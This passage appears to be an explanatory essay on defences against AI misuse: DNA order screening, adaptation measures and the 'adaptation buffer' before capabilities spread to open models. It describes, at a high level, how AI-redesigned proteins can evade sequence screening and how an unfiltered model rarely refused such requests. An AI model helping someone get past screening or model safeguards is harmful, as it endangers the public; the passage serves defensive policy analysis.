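Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins. Someone who gets instructions from an AI model still needs the physical material, whether the model is jailbroken, stolen or openly available. Screening can stop an attack even after every safeguard on the model has failed, and it doesn't restrict most AI users. It doesn't protect against cyberattacks, which don't require such material.

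AI design tools can weaken screening by rewriting a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the one on the screening list. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening programs, all recently updated to handle such proteins, against proteins that AI had redesigned in this way. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), which is better than the standard in the US government's screening framework. The other two improved after a further upgrade.

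Screening therefore also stops being adequate once protein design tools become capable enough. The screening programs had just been repaired when they produced their good results, so those results don't show how long the repairs will last. To find out, researchers could keep the four programs unchanged and test them against each new generation of design tools. Horvitz considers it urgent to develop other approaches to screening, even though the current programs did well. Checks that predict what a protein would do, for example, might be harder to evade than checks on its sequence.

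Besides using better design tools, a buyer might get around screening by finding a supplier that doesn't screen or by asking a language model for help. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested without filters rarely refused such requests. Screening therefore partly depends on the safeguards on AI models, and a developer who counts it as a separate layer should expect some attackers to use the same AI to defeat both.

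### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

Protections outside the model can go well beyond checks on DNA orders. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who has them from adaptation, which reduces the harm from capabilities that people already have. They expect the first kind of measure to become less feasible as more organisations can train advanced models. They cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3.

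Bernardi and colleagues describe three points at which adaptation can reduce harm. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, for example through international agreements to prosecute people who attack infrastructure. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, as when AI helps to protect a power company's network. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, through spare equipment, rapid repairs and compensation. They compare this with road safety in the United Kingdom, where speed limits and public campaigns helped to reduce pedestrian deaths without taking cars off the road.

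In the equation for expected harm, avoidance lowers the number of attempts, defence lowers their chance of success, and remedy lowers the damage from each success. Adaptation therefore reduces how strong a filter needs to be, without making the filter harder to defeat. If each of the three measures halved its term, expected harm would fall to an eighth. The safeguard in the worked example would then stay adequate for about 11 months longer (three doublings) if attackers got no better at defeating it, and about 7 months longer if they did.

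In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a leading model first has a capability and when that capability is widely available. Toner argues that stopping a capability from spreading would require ever more intrusive controls as it becomes cheaper to build, and that society should use the buffer to prepare. Project Glasswing is an attempt to do this. Its members had access to Mythos Preview from April, and by October an open-weight model could produce working attacks on Firefox from published fixes.

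On this view, a safeguard that is certain to fail eventually can still be worth having if people use the time before it fails. That time lasts only until open-weight models catch up, and a developer can extend it only slightly, mainly by preventing others from stealing or copying its model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how fast AI affects the world. Organisations that are slow to change will also be slow to defend themselves against misuse. A hospital has to budget for new software, test it and train its staff, while a criminal group can adopt a new model the day it appears.

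Adaptation also stops being enough when capabilities spread faster than the defences against them. Suppose a hospital needs two years to replace its outdated systems and starts when a leading model first becomes able to break into them. Open models have recently lagged leading ones in hacking by four to seven months. If that lag holds, the hospital would be exposed to an open model with the same ability for the remaining 17 to 20 months. To avoid this, it would have to start well before any model has the capability, based on a forecast.
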